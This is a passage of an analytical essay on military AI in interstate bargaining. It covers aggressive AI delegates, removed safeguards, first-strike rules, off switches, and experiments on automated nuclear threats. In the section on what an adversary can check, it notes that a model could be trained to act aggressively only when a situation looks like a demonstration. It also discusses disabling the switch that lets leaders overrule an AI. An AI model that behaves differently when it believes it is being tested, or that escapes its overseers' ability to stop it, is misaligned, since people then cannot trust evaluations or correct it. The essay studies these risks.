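To do that, A has to know B's cost of war, and B has good reasons to misrepresent it. If A believes the cost is 0.2 when it is really 0.15, the AI insists on 0.7, B concedes no more than 0.65, and A's state gets a war worth 0.3. Choosing too mild an AI does much less harm. One that would accept 0.6 settles with the same adversary at 0.625, only 0.025 less than the most A could have obtained. The best setting is the most aggressive one that still avoids war, so a state that is unsure of its adversary should choose a much milder one.

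The country would probably still choose an AI more aggressive than itself. Jackson and Morelli consider a version of their example in which a country must choose its leader before it knows whether the winner of a war would take 40% or 60% of the loser's wealth. A leader with a bias of 3 obtains a payment of 10 if the stakes turn out low, but goes to war if they turn out high. A leader with a bias of 2 obtains 5 or 10 and never fights. If the opponent's leader is unbiased, the country does better with the more biased leader whenever it puts the chance of low stakes above 80%. A well-informed and perfectly rational country may therefore accept nearly a one-in-five chance of war in exchange for a larger payment in the other cases. Being able to calculate the right degree of aggression reduces the number of wars but does not eliminate them.

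Fershtman and Judd find similar moderation among firms. When owners are uncertain about production costs and the two firms' costs do not rise and fall together, the owners move their managers' incentives back toward profit.

A state may train an AI years before the crisis in which it has to bargain, which adds to the uncertainty. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends Jackson and Morelli's model to a leader who stays in power for a long time. It finds that a country able to select its leader always selects one biased toward war, and that war sometimes comes only after a substantial delay. A long run of favorable settlements would therefore be weak evidence that a state had chosen a safe degree of aggression.

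It is also unclear how precisely anyone could set an AI's attitude to war. Training seems able to shift it. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) suggests that GPT-5.2 tended to put avoiding escalation above winning in simulated crises because it was trained on human feedback. But an error of 0.05 is the difference between the best row of the table and the worst, and the finding does not suggest that training can be that precise.

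Another way to change a delegate's goals avoids this calibration problem but serves a different purpose. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) considers an AI that holds an asset its owner wants to keep. Alice threatens to do something harmful unless the AI hands the asset over. The owner can train the AI to care equally about preventing a second action, which would be just as easy for Alice to carry out but would not harm the owner. If Alice then threatens the second action and the negotiation fails, the owner loses nothing if she carries out the threat. Alice is no worse off, and the owner does not need to estimate anyone's bargaining position, but Alice must believe that the AI really cares about the second action. This might appeal to a state that mainly fears the damage from failed negotiations, but it would not give the state a larger share of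 the prize, which is the purpose of an aggressive delegate.

### Disputes the state would not have started

Now suppose A and B are not already in a dispute, and have lived for years with a division that gives A 0.4 of the prize. A's state would accept this division, but the AI that counts the cost of war as 0.05 would rather attack than accept less than 0.45. B can still prevent a war by conceding at least another 0.05, which would benefit A. But B's government might not survive a public concession, or the territory may be impossible to divide. In either case the AI attacks, and the payoff to A's state falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

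The hard bargaining and the unwanted attack come from the same ranking of outcomes, so further training that removed one would tend to weaken the other. A state could try to separate them with a safeguard that lets the AI fight only in response to an attack or seizure. That would preserve much of the AI's value as a deterrent, but the state would lose the concessions that B makes only to avoid being attacked, which produce the whole gain in Jackson and Morelli's example.

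### A smaller margin for misjudgment

The bargaining range protects both sides from their own mistakes, and an aggressive delegate uses up part of that protection. Until now A and B have agreed on the odds. Suppose that A puts its own chance of winning at p_A and B puts its own at p_B, and that neither changes its estimate when the other disagrees. A accepts any share x above p_A - c_A. B accepts any x below 1 - p_B + c_B. A share that satisfies both exists only if

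p_A + p_B - 1 < c_A + c_B

Accurate estimates add up to 1, which makes the left side zero. If both parties are optimistic, their estimates add up to more than 1, and bargaining fails once the excess is larger than the combined cost of war.

In the base case that margin is 0.4. If each side puts its chance of winning at 0.65, the excess is 0.3, and they can still agree on a share between 0.45 and 0.55. If A brings in the AI that counts its cost of war as 0.05, the margin falls to 0.25. The AI demands at least 0.6 while B still offers at most 0.55, so the same optimism now leads to war. Neither the AI's preferences nor the optimism alone would have caused this war.

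If B brings in an AI of the same kind, the margin for error falls to 0.1, a quarter of the original, and bargaining fails if each side puts its chances at 0.56. When the estimates are accurate, the AIs cancel each other's advantage and both states get 0.5, as they did at the start.

Fearon's point about private information explains why the two sides may still disagree in their estimates after talking. A government that has just discovered a weakness in its adversary's air defenses will not reveal the weakness to prove that its optimism is justified. An aggressive delegate does not make such secrets easier to share.

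### When the adversary pushes back

A threat meant to deter can also provoke, and firms that hire aggressive managers face a similar risk. In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners want aggressive managers when firms compete over how much to produce, because a rival that expects a firm to produce more will produce less itself. When firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price, a rival responds to a price cut by cutting its own price. Owners then do better with managers who are less aggressive than profit-maximizers. Prices rise, and both firms earn more than they would with profit-maximizing managers. The case for an aggressive delegate therefore depends on whether the rival backs down or responds aggressively too.

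The base case assumes that B can respond only by conceding more. In reality B could also arm. The AI that counts the cost of war as 0.05 gains A 0.075, but each 0.01 that B's buildup takes off A's chance of winning lowers A's settlement by 0.01. If A's chance falls from 0.5 to below 0.425, A ends up worse off than it would have been with no aggressive AI and no buildup.

People may also react differently to a machine than to a person. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which people bargained more fairly when they acted through a programmed agent, which suggests that those who delegate do not always choose the toughest delegate available. But it also cites a survey of more than 160 studies of people playing against computers, which found that they behaved more selfishly than they did toward humans and sometimes learned to exploit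 an opponent they knew was a computer. These were laboratory games rather than confrontations between states, but the survey gives a government reason to doubt that its adversary would simply give in to an AI.

The reaction also extends beyond one negotiation. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) expect that when preferences conflict, the AI assistants that commit fastest and hardest will serve their users best. They add that the person on the other side may feel coerced and trust the user less, without either of them realizing that the assistant is to blame. Among states, this loss of trust would make later promises harder to believe, including the promise to stop after a concession. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also warns that delegation to AI could make conflict emerge faster, which would leave less time to work out a concession.

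B's response to A probably depends on how much time B has. In a crisis that lasts a few days, B cannot build new forces, so it can only concede or fight. Over a ten-year rivalry, it can arm, find allies or train an aggressive AI of its own. A state that judged its delegate by the first few crises would see the concessions long before the buildup.

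## What removing safeguards buys in bargaining

An AI with aggressive preferences wins concessions because it is less averse to war than its state is, although its preferences do not affect how much a war would harm either side. Removing safeguards, such as bans on attacking power stations or on firing before anyone has confirmed an enemy attack, makes war worse for the adversary or easier for the AI's state to win. The adversary may then concede more to avoid war, even if the AI is exactly as averse to it as its state is.

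Lifting a limit can affect three quantities in the bargaining model: the adversary's cost of war (c_B), the state's chance of winning (p) and the advantage of attacking first. A higher cost to the adversary or a better chance of winning can bring the state a larger share of the prize, but a larger first-strike advantage can leave no settlement that both sides would keep.

### The power to hurt

*The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, distinguishes brute force from coercion. A state using brute force overcomes an enemy's strength and takes what it wants. Coercion relies on what Schelling calls the power to hurt, which gains nothing directly and works only because the victim will give something up to avoid more pain. Unlike brute force, the power to hurt is most successful when held in reserve. In 1847 the United States captured Mexico City and,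 with little brutality, traded it for everything it wanted from the war. It did not have to say what it could do to the city, because its guns had already shelled Vera Cruz into surrender.

In most earlier wars, an army had to defeat the enemy's army before it could harm the enemy's population enough to force a surrender. Germany could hit London with V-2 rockets without defeating the British army, but the rockets carried too little explosive to make Britain surrender. Nuclear weapons removed the need to win first. If a state's missiles and cyber weapons can already reach an adversary's cities, its own rules may restrain it more than the adversary's defenses do. In that case, lifting the rules increases its leverage without any new weapon.

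Suppose that A's AI is banned from attacking B's electricity grid, and that lifting the ban raises B's cost of war from 0.2 to 0.3. (These figures extend the base case and are illustrative, not taken from a published study.) B will then concede up to 0.8 of the prize instead of 0.7, so the bargaining range widens to 0.3-0.8, and splitting that range evenly gives A 0.55 instead of 0.5. A could gain the same amount by lifting a different limit that lowers its odds of winning. For example, if letting its AI strike airfields close to housing raises A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.55, and B's cost stays at 0.2, the range moves to 0.35-0.75 and A again gets 0.55.

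The two routes differ once B copies A:

| What changes | Bargaining range | A's share if they settle | War is worth to A | War is worth to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base case) | 0.3-0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A can do more harm | 0.3-0.8 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Both can do more harm | 0.2-0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A fights better | 0.35-0.75 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Both fight better, equally | 0.3-0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

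Schelling wrote that "Opposing strengths may cancel each other, pain and grief do not." If both sides get better at fighting, the settlement returns to 0.5 and a war still leaves each with 0.3. If both become able to do more harm, the settlement also returns to 0.5, but a war leaves each with only 0.2.

The main difference from aggressive preferences is that removing safeguards widens the bargaining range. The AI that minded war less cut the room for misjudgment from 0.4 to 0.25, whereas lifting one side's ban on grid attacks raises it to 0.5. Two governments that each put their chance of winning at 0.65 would go to war with the aggressive AI in charge but could still settle with the unrestrained one. If both sides lift their bans, the room for misjudgment grows to 0.6. The model therefore suggests that wars would be less frequent but more destructive. A war would destroy 0.6 of the prize's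 value instead of 0.4, so lifting both bans reduces the expected damage only if it makes war less likely by more than a third.

The two methods also suit different bargaining positions. If A can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, lifting the ban raises its share from nearly 0.7 to nearly 0.8. If B makes the offer, A still gets little more than 0.3, because A would do no better in a war than before. Aggressive preferences, by contrast, help A most when B makes the offer.

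Even with a wider bargaining range, A can still demand too much, as with an aggressive delegate, if it overestimates B's cost of war, for instance because B has quietly protected its grid. Fearon finds that when A is unsure of that cost, A's best demand usually carries some chance of war unless its own costs are large.

### Threats the AI would decline to carry out

An AI that shares its state's ranking will not ruin the state to carry out a threat. In the earlier example of a ruinous threat, A would have given up the whole prize rather than fight a war worth -0.1 to it. Lifting every ban might raise B's cost of war to 0.9, but war would still be worth -0.1 to A. The AI would give way as the government would, and B would foresee this and have no reason to concede anything. Removing safeguards can address an adversary's doubt that A is allowed to carry out a threat, but not its doubt that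 A would ruin itself to do so.

The same reasoning limits the harm that A can credibly threaten within a war it is willing to fight. Schelling notes that carrying out the American threat to destroy Soviet society after a surprise attack would do nothing to stop the attack. An AI that ranks outcomes as its state does inflicts extra harm only when that is useful at the time, for example to force an early surrender or convince the enemy that worse will follow. If attacking the grid would bring only reprisals, the AI will not do it, and B's expected cost of war stays at 0.2 even after the ban is removed. The settlement of 0.55 therefore depends on attacking the grid being worthwhile once the war has begun.

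Automatic retaliation would avoid this difficulty. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, revisits Schelling's "little black box", which retaliates without any human decision. The more automatic the box is, the less an enemy gains by testing its owner's resolve. But the box follows a fixed instruction instead of weighing outcomes as its state would, and nobody can veto it, so building one involves much more than removing a safeguard. Johnson argues that the danger of unintended nuclear war outweighs any likely bargaining benefit. He acknowledges that his argument is mostly deductive, because there is little evidence on nuclear escalation to test it against.

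### Costs that remain with the state

Lifting a ban in software does not change the laws of war or the opinions of allies. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, for instance, requires the states bound by it to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian, whether or not their software performs the check. If reprisals, sanctions and lost allies add 0.1 to A's losses from war, they cancel the extra 0.1 that A can inflict on B. The settlement returns to 0.5, and war is worth only 0.2 to A.

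A can suffer some of these losses even without a war. If an ally closes a base worth 0.05 of the prize as soon as A announces the change, A loses everything it gained in the settlement.

The AI may also ignore such costs if its builders relied on the ban to protect alliances and never included allies in its ranking of outcomes. Once the ban is gone, such an AI will treat a war as costing 0.2 when it would cost the state 0.3. It then has aggressive preferences, like the AI that bombed hospitals once the prohibition on doing so was gone.

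Removing safeguards may also lose a government more public support than its lawyers expect. Inkstick's *Do Civilian Deaths Reduce Support for the Pentagon* describes a dissertation by Roblin, who ran six survey experiments on how people react to civilian deaths. Support for using force fell as the deaths went from accidental to foreseeable to intentional, a pattern that followed moral rather than legal reasoning. People were less concerned about civilians when the strike was militarily effective, but the concern persisted. A government that has deliberately removed a check on civilian harm will find it harder to describe the resulting deaths as accidents. However, what people say in a survey about a described strike may be a poor guide to how voters or allied governments would act in a real war.

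### First-strike advantage

Lifting limits on the harm a military AI may do widens the bargaining range, but lifting limits on when it may fire can eliminate that range. For example, a rule that the AI must hold fire until someone has confirmed an attack reassures the adversary that it will not lose its forces to a surprise attack. Without the rule, each side has to worry that the other will shoot first.

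Fearon compares this problem to two gunslingers in a town with no effective sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face an open gunfight. Both would benefit from an agreement to leave each other alone, but neither can trust the other to keep it. Threatening to retaliate does not help, because whoever is shot first may not survive to do it.

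In the bargaining model, let d be the amount by which attacking first raises a side's chance of winning, and suppose that it is the same for both. A can expect p + d - c_A from a surprise attack, so it will keep a settlement only if its share x is at least that large. B will keep it only if x is no more than p - d + c_B. Some share satisfies both conditions only if

2d ≤ c_A + c_B

With costs of 0.2 each, the right side is 0.4. If d is 0.15, the left side is 0.3 and peace is possible, but only shares between 0.45 and 0.55 are now stable. If d is 0.25, the left side is 0.5 and no share is stable. An even split would give each party 0.5, more than the 0.3 it could expect if both attacked at once, but either could expect 0.55 from breaking the agreement with a surprise attack.

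A state may still be tempted to drop its hold-fire rule, because it gains if it is the only one to do so. Suppose d is 0.25 and only A drops its rule. B's AI still waits for confirmation, so B can start a war only openly and at even odds. A now needs at least 0.55 to keep the peace, while B will concede up to 0.7. Every settlement in that range gives A more than the original 0.5. B can respond by dropping its own rule, and then no stable settlement remains.

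Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often eliminate every settlement that both sides would prefer to war. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the benefits of striking first, they did not reason that one side would want to attack however they resolved the dispute. They had lived in peace with the same military technology before the crisis. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages more often make other causes of war worse. They narrow the range of acceptable settlements, which makes it more likely that private information or a prize that is hard to divide will prevent a deal.

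This is a good reason not to treat the failure at d = 0.25 as a forecast. But it is less reassuring about software, because a government could drop a hold-fire rule during a crisis, and the two sides would then have no history of living in peace without it. Powell (2006) places pre-emptive attacks in a wider group of commitment problems in which large, rapid shifts of power can make bargaining fail. An overnight change of rules could cause such a shift.

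Some of what people call offensive advantage does not have this effect. Fearon finds that if attacking merely costs less than defending, the bargaining range narrows but the gunslingers' problem does not arise. If new weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely, the range may widen, because states that care most about survival will see war as more dangerous.

The size of d also depends on whether forces can survive an attack. Schelling observes that less deadly guns, which let an injured gunfighter shoot back, might have made gunfighters more cautious. A gains little by dropping its hold-fire rule if B's missiles would survive a surprise attack, but if they would not, dropping the rule may frighten B into attacking. Making war more destructive can partly offset this danger. With costs of 0.3 on each side, a d of 0.25 again leaves stable settlements between 0.45 and 0.55.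 This would be a poor trade, however, because any war that still occurred would do more harm.

### Restraint as an asset

Although safeguards can limit a state's leverage, some also add to it. Schelling points out that a threat must come with an assurance that the victim can avoid the pain by complying. Soldiers have little reason to surrender to drones that will kill them either way, so a safeguard that makes the drones recognize a surrender can shorten a battle.

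Strong states prevail only about a third of the time when they try to coerce others. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly attributes many of these failures to targets who expected punishment even if they complied. He calls this an "assurance dilemma", because whatever makes a threat more credible tends to make the promise to spare a target that complies less credible. Defense Priorities (2025) compares such a target to someone held at gunpoint who expects to be shot regardless and so grabs for the gun.

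Pauly's main cases are attempts to stop South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons, so it is unclear how far his explanation extends to territorial disputes or to machines. An AI that shares its state's preferences at least does not favor punishment for its own sake, so giving in to it is safer than giving in to an aggressive AI. But the adversary may see only that the safeguards have been removed. Johnson also expects AI to make it harder for a state to show both that it is resolved to fight and that it is willing to hold fire for now, because decisions at machine speed leave little time for subtle signals.

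Restraint during a war can also preserve the power to hurt. In 1962, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara proposed that even in a nuclear war the United States should aim at the enemy's forces and spare its cities, to give the enemy the strongest incentive to spare American ones. Schelling notes that a state can keep threatening cities only while they are still standing. An AI that attacks them at the start because doing so is militarily efficient removes that threat, and the enemy then has less to lose by attacking cities in return. A very good forecaster would see this without being told, but a rule protects the state in case its AI fails to see it.

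The best measurements of the benefits of restraint come from counterinsurgency. *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro 2017) draws on detailed records from Iraq and Afghanistan. In Iraq, the median incident in which Coalition forces harmed civilians led to about two more insurgent attacks in the average district over the next two weeks, and about 1.6 fewer tips to the Coalition across the province over the next week. In Afghanistan, attacks on the NATO-led force, ISAF, stayed higher for 14 weeks after it killed civilians. Harming civilians also hurt the insurgents, but less.

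In July 2009, ISAF's commander, General Stanley McChrystal, told his troops to accept more risk to protect civilians, a policy that became known as "courageous restraint". The number of civilians ISAF killed or wounded per combat incident fell from about 0.04 to 0.02. Felter and Shapiro also describe a Marine unit in Helmand that held its fire while an angry crowd injured several Marines with rocks and bricks. In the following months, the unit was among the most successful in the country at finding roadside bombs, largely because local people told the Marines where the bombs were.

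The policy had drawbacks. When gunmen in a thick-walled building seriously wounded a US Army Ranger, commanders refused his unit a missile strike and ordered it to withdraw. Felter and Shapiro think the limits on firepower also protected the Taliban, who caused most civilian deaths, and so probably contributed to a rise in total civilian deaths that year. Not every ally welcomed the restraint, because Afghan forces relied on American firepower. McChrystal's successor, David Petraeus, kept the emphasis on civilians but forbade subordinate commanders to add their own restrictions. A more favorable analysis in War on the Rocks reports that ISAF-caused civilian deaths fell by 69 percent by 2012, and that troop deaths during firefights did not show the sustained rise one would expect if the restrictions had been getting soldiers killed.

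In the bargaining model, if harming civilians lowered A's chance of winning by 0.05, that would cancel A's gain from raising B's cost of war to 0.3. But the evidence from Iraq and Afghanistan does not show that harming civilians would have this effect in a war between two states. Felter and Shapiro themselves say that civilian casualties do little to stop a conventional army from massing firepower and seizing ground. Local people's cooperation is likely to matter more if the winner has to occupy the ground it has taken.

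Between major powers, restraint may be most valuable before any fighting starts. In Fearon's account of preventive war, a state that expects its rival to grow much stronger may attack now, even if it knows the rival does not intend to attack, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later. The rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit its new strength. If B learns that A is about to lift the ban on grid attacks, B may reason the same way. A gains 0.05 if B concedes but falls from 0.5 to 0.3 if B attacks, so lifting the ban benefits A only if it raises the chance of war by less than 20 percentage points.

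In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) worry that adversaries might attack the United States because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that its AI will soon let it threaten their survival. They propose, among other things, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents where developers describe how a model should behave. Ideally, a model trained on such a specification would refuse to help threaten another state's survival. A government that removed this refusal would lose whatever reassurance the refusal had given its adversaries.

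Patell and Guest think restraint could work even if it only partly reassures an adversary. The adversary may doubt that the United States will gain an advantage, or may expect to catch up in time. Restraint would then only have to keep the adversary's fear below the point at which it would start a war, perhaps for just a few years. They also concede that anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. An adversary would therefore need to know both that the original model refuses and that nobody has altered it since.

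## Whether an adversary would believe it

An adversary cannot easily find out what a state's military AI would do, so the state has difficulty using the AI to frighten the adversary, just as it would have difficulty reassuring it. An aggressive delegate won concessions for A only on the assumption that B knew the AI was aggressive and that A's leaders could not overrule it. Economists have studied what happens without these assumptions in work on hired agents whose contracts are secret or easy to change.

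### When the adversary cannot see the delegate

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that a secret contract with an agent cannot work as a commitment if everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of employing an agent, such as getting the agent to work hard, and that employer and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. The game then has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with an agent as without one. (In a Nash equilibrium, nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy.) But Katz adds that these conditions typically do not hold. A secret contract may then commit the agent as a side effect of terms meant only to motivate the agent or share risk.

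In the base case, secrecy can remove the gain from installing an aggressive AI. Suppose B makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing which of two AIs A has installed. One shares A's view of war and accepts anything above 0.3. The other, the aggressive AI, counts the cost of war as 0.05 and rejects anything below 0.45. B must make the same offer either way. If it offers 0.5, both AIs accept, and A gains nothing from the aggressive one. If it offers 0.35, the AI that shares A's view accepts, but the aggressive AI starts a war worth only 0.3 to A. A therefore has no reason to install the aggressive AI in secret. B can work this out, so it offers little more than 0.3.

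B does not have to be certain that the AI is aggressive before it concedes more. An offer of 0.45 leaves B with 0.55. A low offer leaves B with nearly 0.7 if the AI shares A's view, but only 0.3 if the AI is aggressive and goes to war. B therefore does better with the higher offer if it puts the chance of an aggressive AI above 37.5%. But A gains just as much if B's suspicion is false, without the risk of an unwanted war. A would therefore rather bluff, which gives B another reason to discount what A says about its AI.

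Sometimes the visible act of delegating reveals the hidden contract. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives an example in which a proposer has $6 to divide and can offer a responder either $1 or $5. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. The responder can pay an agent to answer instead, under either a tough contract that rewards the agent for refusing $1 or a weak one that rewards accepting any offer. The proposer sees the agent but not the contract. If the proposer offers $5, it keeps $1 for certain. If it offers $1, it keeps $5 under a weak contract and nothing under a tough one, so the low offer is better on average whenever the chance of a weak contract exceeds one in five.

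In one kind of equilibrium, the responder hires nobody, because the proposer would assume that any agent was weak. In the other, the responder hires a tough agent and receives the $5. Koçkesen and Ok find the second more plausible, since nobody would pay an agent to accept $1 that they could have accepted themselves. This argument does not carry over well to AI, because militaries buy AI for its speed and low cost, so B cannot conclude from the purchase alone that A wanted a delegate more aggressive than itself.

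*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes other situations in which hidden delegation helps the side that delegates. Whether it helps depends on whether the delegate receives incentives or instructions, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely the other side is to observe the delegation. In the base case, A has a reason to choose the aggressive AI even if B's spies have only an even chance of learning which one it installed. If they find out, A gets 0.45. If they don't, a low offer leads to a war worth 0.3 to A, which is almost what A would have received anyway. B can follow this reasoning, and may make the higher offer even when its spies learn nothing.

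Secrecy is less of a problem for removing safeguards, because A may have its own reasons to remove them. If attacking B's electricity grid would help A in a war, A gains from lifting a ban on such attacks whether or not B knows, so B can expect A to have lifted it. A's bargaining benefit also grows steadily as B becomes more confident that the ban is gone, rather than depending on a threshold. If B is only half sure, it expects losses of 0.25 from a war, and an even split gives A 0.525, halfway between the original 0.5 and the 0.55 that A would get if B were certain.

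This resembles the side effect that Katz describes, where the employer also has its own reasons for the terms that commit the agent. A military parallel would be an air defense system that has only seconds to react, so its owner has to let software fire without approval. An adversary can infer this from the speed of its own missiles. The drawback for A is that B will also doubt any claim that A has kept a safeguard when A would be better off without it.

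### When the state can change its mind

Even a publicly visible delegate is a weak commitment if its state can give it new instructions. An aggressive delegate is useful because it would do something its state would regret. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) explains that if the adversary defies the delegate, the state and the delegate can both gain by cancelling their contract and sharing what they save by not carrying out the threat. If they can do this freely, the adversary expects them to, and the contract has no strategic effect.

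Obstacles to renegotiation can preserve some of the effect. Gerratana and Koçkesen consider an employer who cannot see what the other side has done. If an agent says the adversary has defied them and asks for new terms, the employer may not believe it and may refuse, leaving the original contract in place. This can sustain a tough bargaining position in an ultimatum game, though it fails in some other games. Delay can also help. *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, by Bester and Sákovics, studies a seller whose intermediary can break off talks with a buyer to renegotiate its own contract. Because this takes time, renegotiation does not eliminate the whole commitment.

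Both obstacles seem smaller for an AI. A human agent has to agree to a new contract, but a state can retrain, replace or switch off its AI without compensating it. Leaders who follow a crisis through their own intelligence services will also usually know whether the adversary has given way. Retraining and testing a model takes time, which might make its preferences hard to change in a crisis lasting a few days, but a state with an off switch doesn't need to change them.

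B's doubts about the AI's preferences and about whether A would recall it combine to lower B's estimate of the risk of war. Suppose B is 60% sure that A's AI is aggressive, and thinks there is an even chance that A's leaders would overrule it in time and accept a low offer. The chance that a low offer leads to war is then 30%. B would concede more only if that chance reached 37.5%, so it does not, even though it believes the AI is probably aggressive.

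An off switch weakens the threat from removed safeguards less than the threat from aggressive preferences, because an AI that ranks outcomes as its leaders do will seldom do something they want to stop. The switch can still matter if leaders come under pressure during a war. For example, A's allies may demand that A restore the ban on grid attacks after the first reports of patients dying in hospitals without power. If B expects this, it will concede less beforehand.

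Disabling the switch would worsen the assurance dilemma that Pauly describes. Lonergan (2025) argues in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that autonomy may make a threat more credible if a state can signal it effectively, but may ruin any reassurance if the state cannot easily take the decision back. Even uncertainty about whether it can do so may have the same effect. A could program the AI to stop if B complies, but B would then have to trust the AI to recognize compliance.

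### What an adversary can check

A can fake the obvious proof that its AI is aggressive, a demonstration in which witnesses watch the AI handle simulated crises. A chooses the crises, and it can show one model and deploy another. It can also train a model to act aggressively only when a situation looks like a demonstration. Handing over the model would not prove that it is aggressive either, because, as Lonergan notes, even the engineers who build generative models have difficulty working out what reasoning produced a given output.

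Any proof would also go out of date. Patell and Guest describe a "type shift" problem in signals between states. A signal that would be credible if a government's intentions were fixed may fail because officials leave office or change their minds. With an AI, a single round of retraining could cause such a change without any outsider seeing it. B would have to keep checking that the model A has deployed is the one B examined.

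Removed safeguards leave more evidence. Rules of engagement have to reach the soldiers who apply them, contracts pass through vendors and lawyers, and a strike on the kind of target that A used to spare is hard to hide. The Pentagon's January 2026 demand for "any lawful use" of vendors' models, for example, was public. B can learn from such evidence what A permits, but not whether an engineer has left a filter in place or whether a human approved a particular strike.

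A could offer stronger proof by letting B examine its system, but this would also show B how to beat it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, think states are very unlikely to share the source code of an automated nuclear system, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. With a working copy of A's AI, B could test thousands of provocations to find the largest one that wouldn't trigger a response, or learn which false sensor readings would keep the AI from firing.

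Even without a technical flaw, full disclosure can reduce A's gain. Suppose B knows that A's AI is aggressive but not how aggressive. B thinks there is a 70% chance that the AI will accept no less than 0.6 and a 30% chance that it will settle for 0.45. Offering 0.6 leaves B with 0.4. Offering 0.45 leaves B with only 0.375 on average, because war is likely, so B offers 0.6. If A proved that its AI would settle for 0.45, B would offer only that. A therefore wants B to know that the AI is dangerous, but not the smallest share it would accept.

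This leaves A with weaker evidence, such as public statements on which its leaders stake their reputations. Schwartz and Horowitz expect adversaries to find claims of nuclear automation more believable from a state that is losing on the battlefield, or from an autocrat known to distrust his military. They add that a state caught bluffing will find it harder to convince anyone later. They also argue that a claim can work even if the adversary isn't certain it is true, as happens in the base case once B's suspicion passes 37.5%.

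### A survey experiment on automated nuclear threats

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) provides the best evidence on how people respond to such claims. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation makes nuclear threats more credible because a computer does not take into account how ruinous a launch would be unless it is programmed to. To test this, they asked British citizens and members of Parliament (MPs) to imagine that Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

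One version left the decision to Putin. In the other, Russia's AI would make the final decision and launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the automated version, they also confirmed that the system was on. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this red line, and said whether they would support crossing it.

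In Study 1, conducted in September 2023, each of 800 citizens read one version. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more willing to back down, and 20% strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 10.9% of the other group. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported crossing it. Automation did not significantly increase respondents' sense of threat from Russia, their support for military spending or their opposition to nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz suspect that any nuclear threat, automated or not, pushed these answers close to their limits.

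Study 2, in February 2024, put the same questions to about 1,060 citizens but left out the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. Study 3 used this milder wording with 117 MPs in October 2024. Because the group was small, each MP read both versions, in random order.

| Effect of automation | Study 1 (800 citizens) | Study 2 (about 1,060 citizens) | Study 3 (117 MPs) |
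|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | None: about 39% in both versions |
| Support for crossing the red line | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent". Their theory is that automation makes people back down by making the threat more believable, but the MPs became more willing to back down without finding the threat any more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine that nobody could reason with, so they preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Alternatively, MPs may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to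 voters. The experiment did not test either explanation.

The MPs could also see which feature the researchers had changed, and this may have influenced some of their answers, though it would not explain why only one of their main answers changed. There is stronger evidence that the public finds automated threats more credible, since this result appeared in both large samples and persisted with the milder wording. But all three studies measured reactions to a written scenario, and MPs facing a real invasion would have advisers, allies and classified intelligence.

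The experiment compared a human decision with an automatic one, and both versions threatened the same strike in response to the same trigger. It did not compare AIs with different preferences or safeguards.

For aggressive preferences, the studies support the narrower claim that some people take a threat more seriously when nobody can reconsider it. An aggressive AI's threat would also have to be impossible to reconsider, and the adversary would have to be convinced of the AI's preferences as well. Intelligence agencies could plausibly confirm that an order was given or a system activated, but it is much harder to see how they could confirm that a neural network is less averse to war than its government. The 12.3 points therefore probably overstate what a real state could gain by announcing that it had an aggressive AI.

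The results provide even less evidence about removed safeguards. An AI that shared Putin's ranking of outcomes but had no safeguards would still weigh NATO's retaliation before launching, so it would be more like the version in which Putin decides than the automated one. The experiment also did not vary how much harm Russia could do, and in the bargaining model, removing safeguards gains leverage by increasing the harm a state can do.

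### Perimeter and a possible US counterpart

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, came closer than any other known system to the machine in the experiment, but it left the final launch decision to a human and was not built to win concessions. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, it came online in 1985. If its radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors detected a nuclear explosion and the leadership did not respond, launch authority passed to a bunker staffed by either one officer or three, depending on the account. The system could not fire the command rockets unless they acted.

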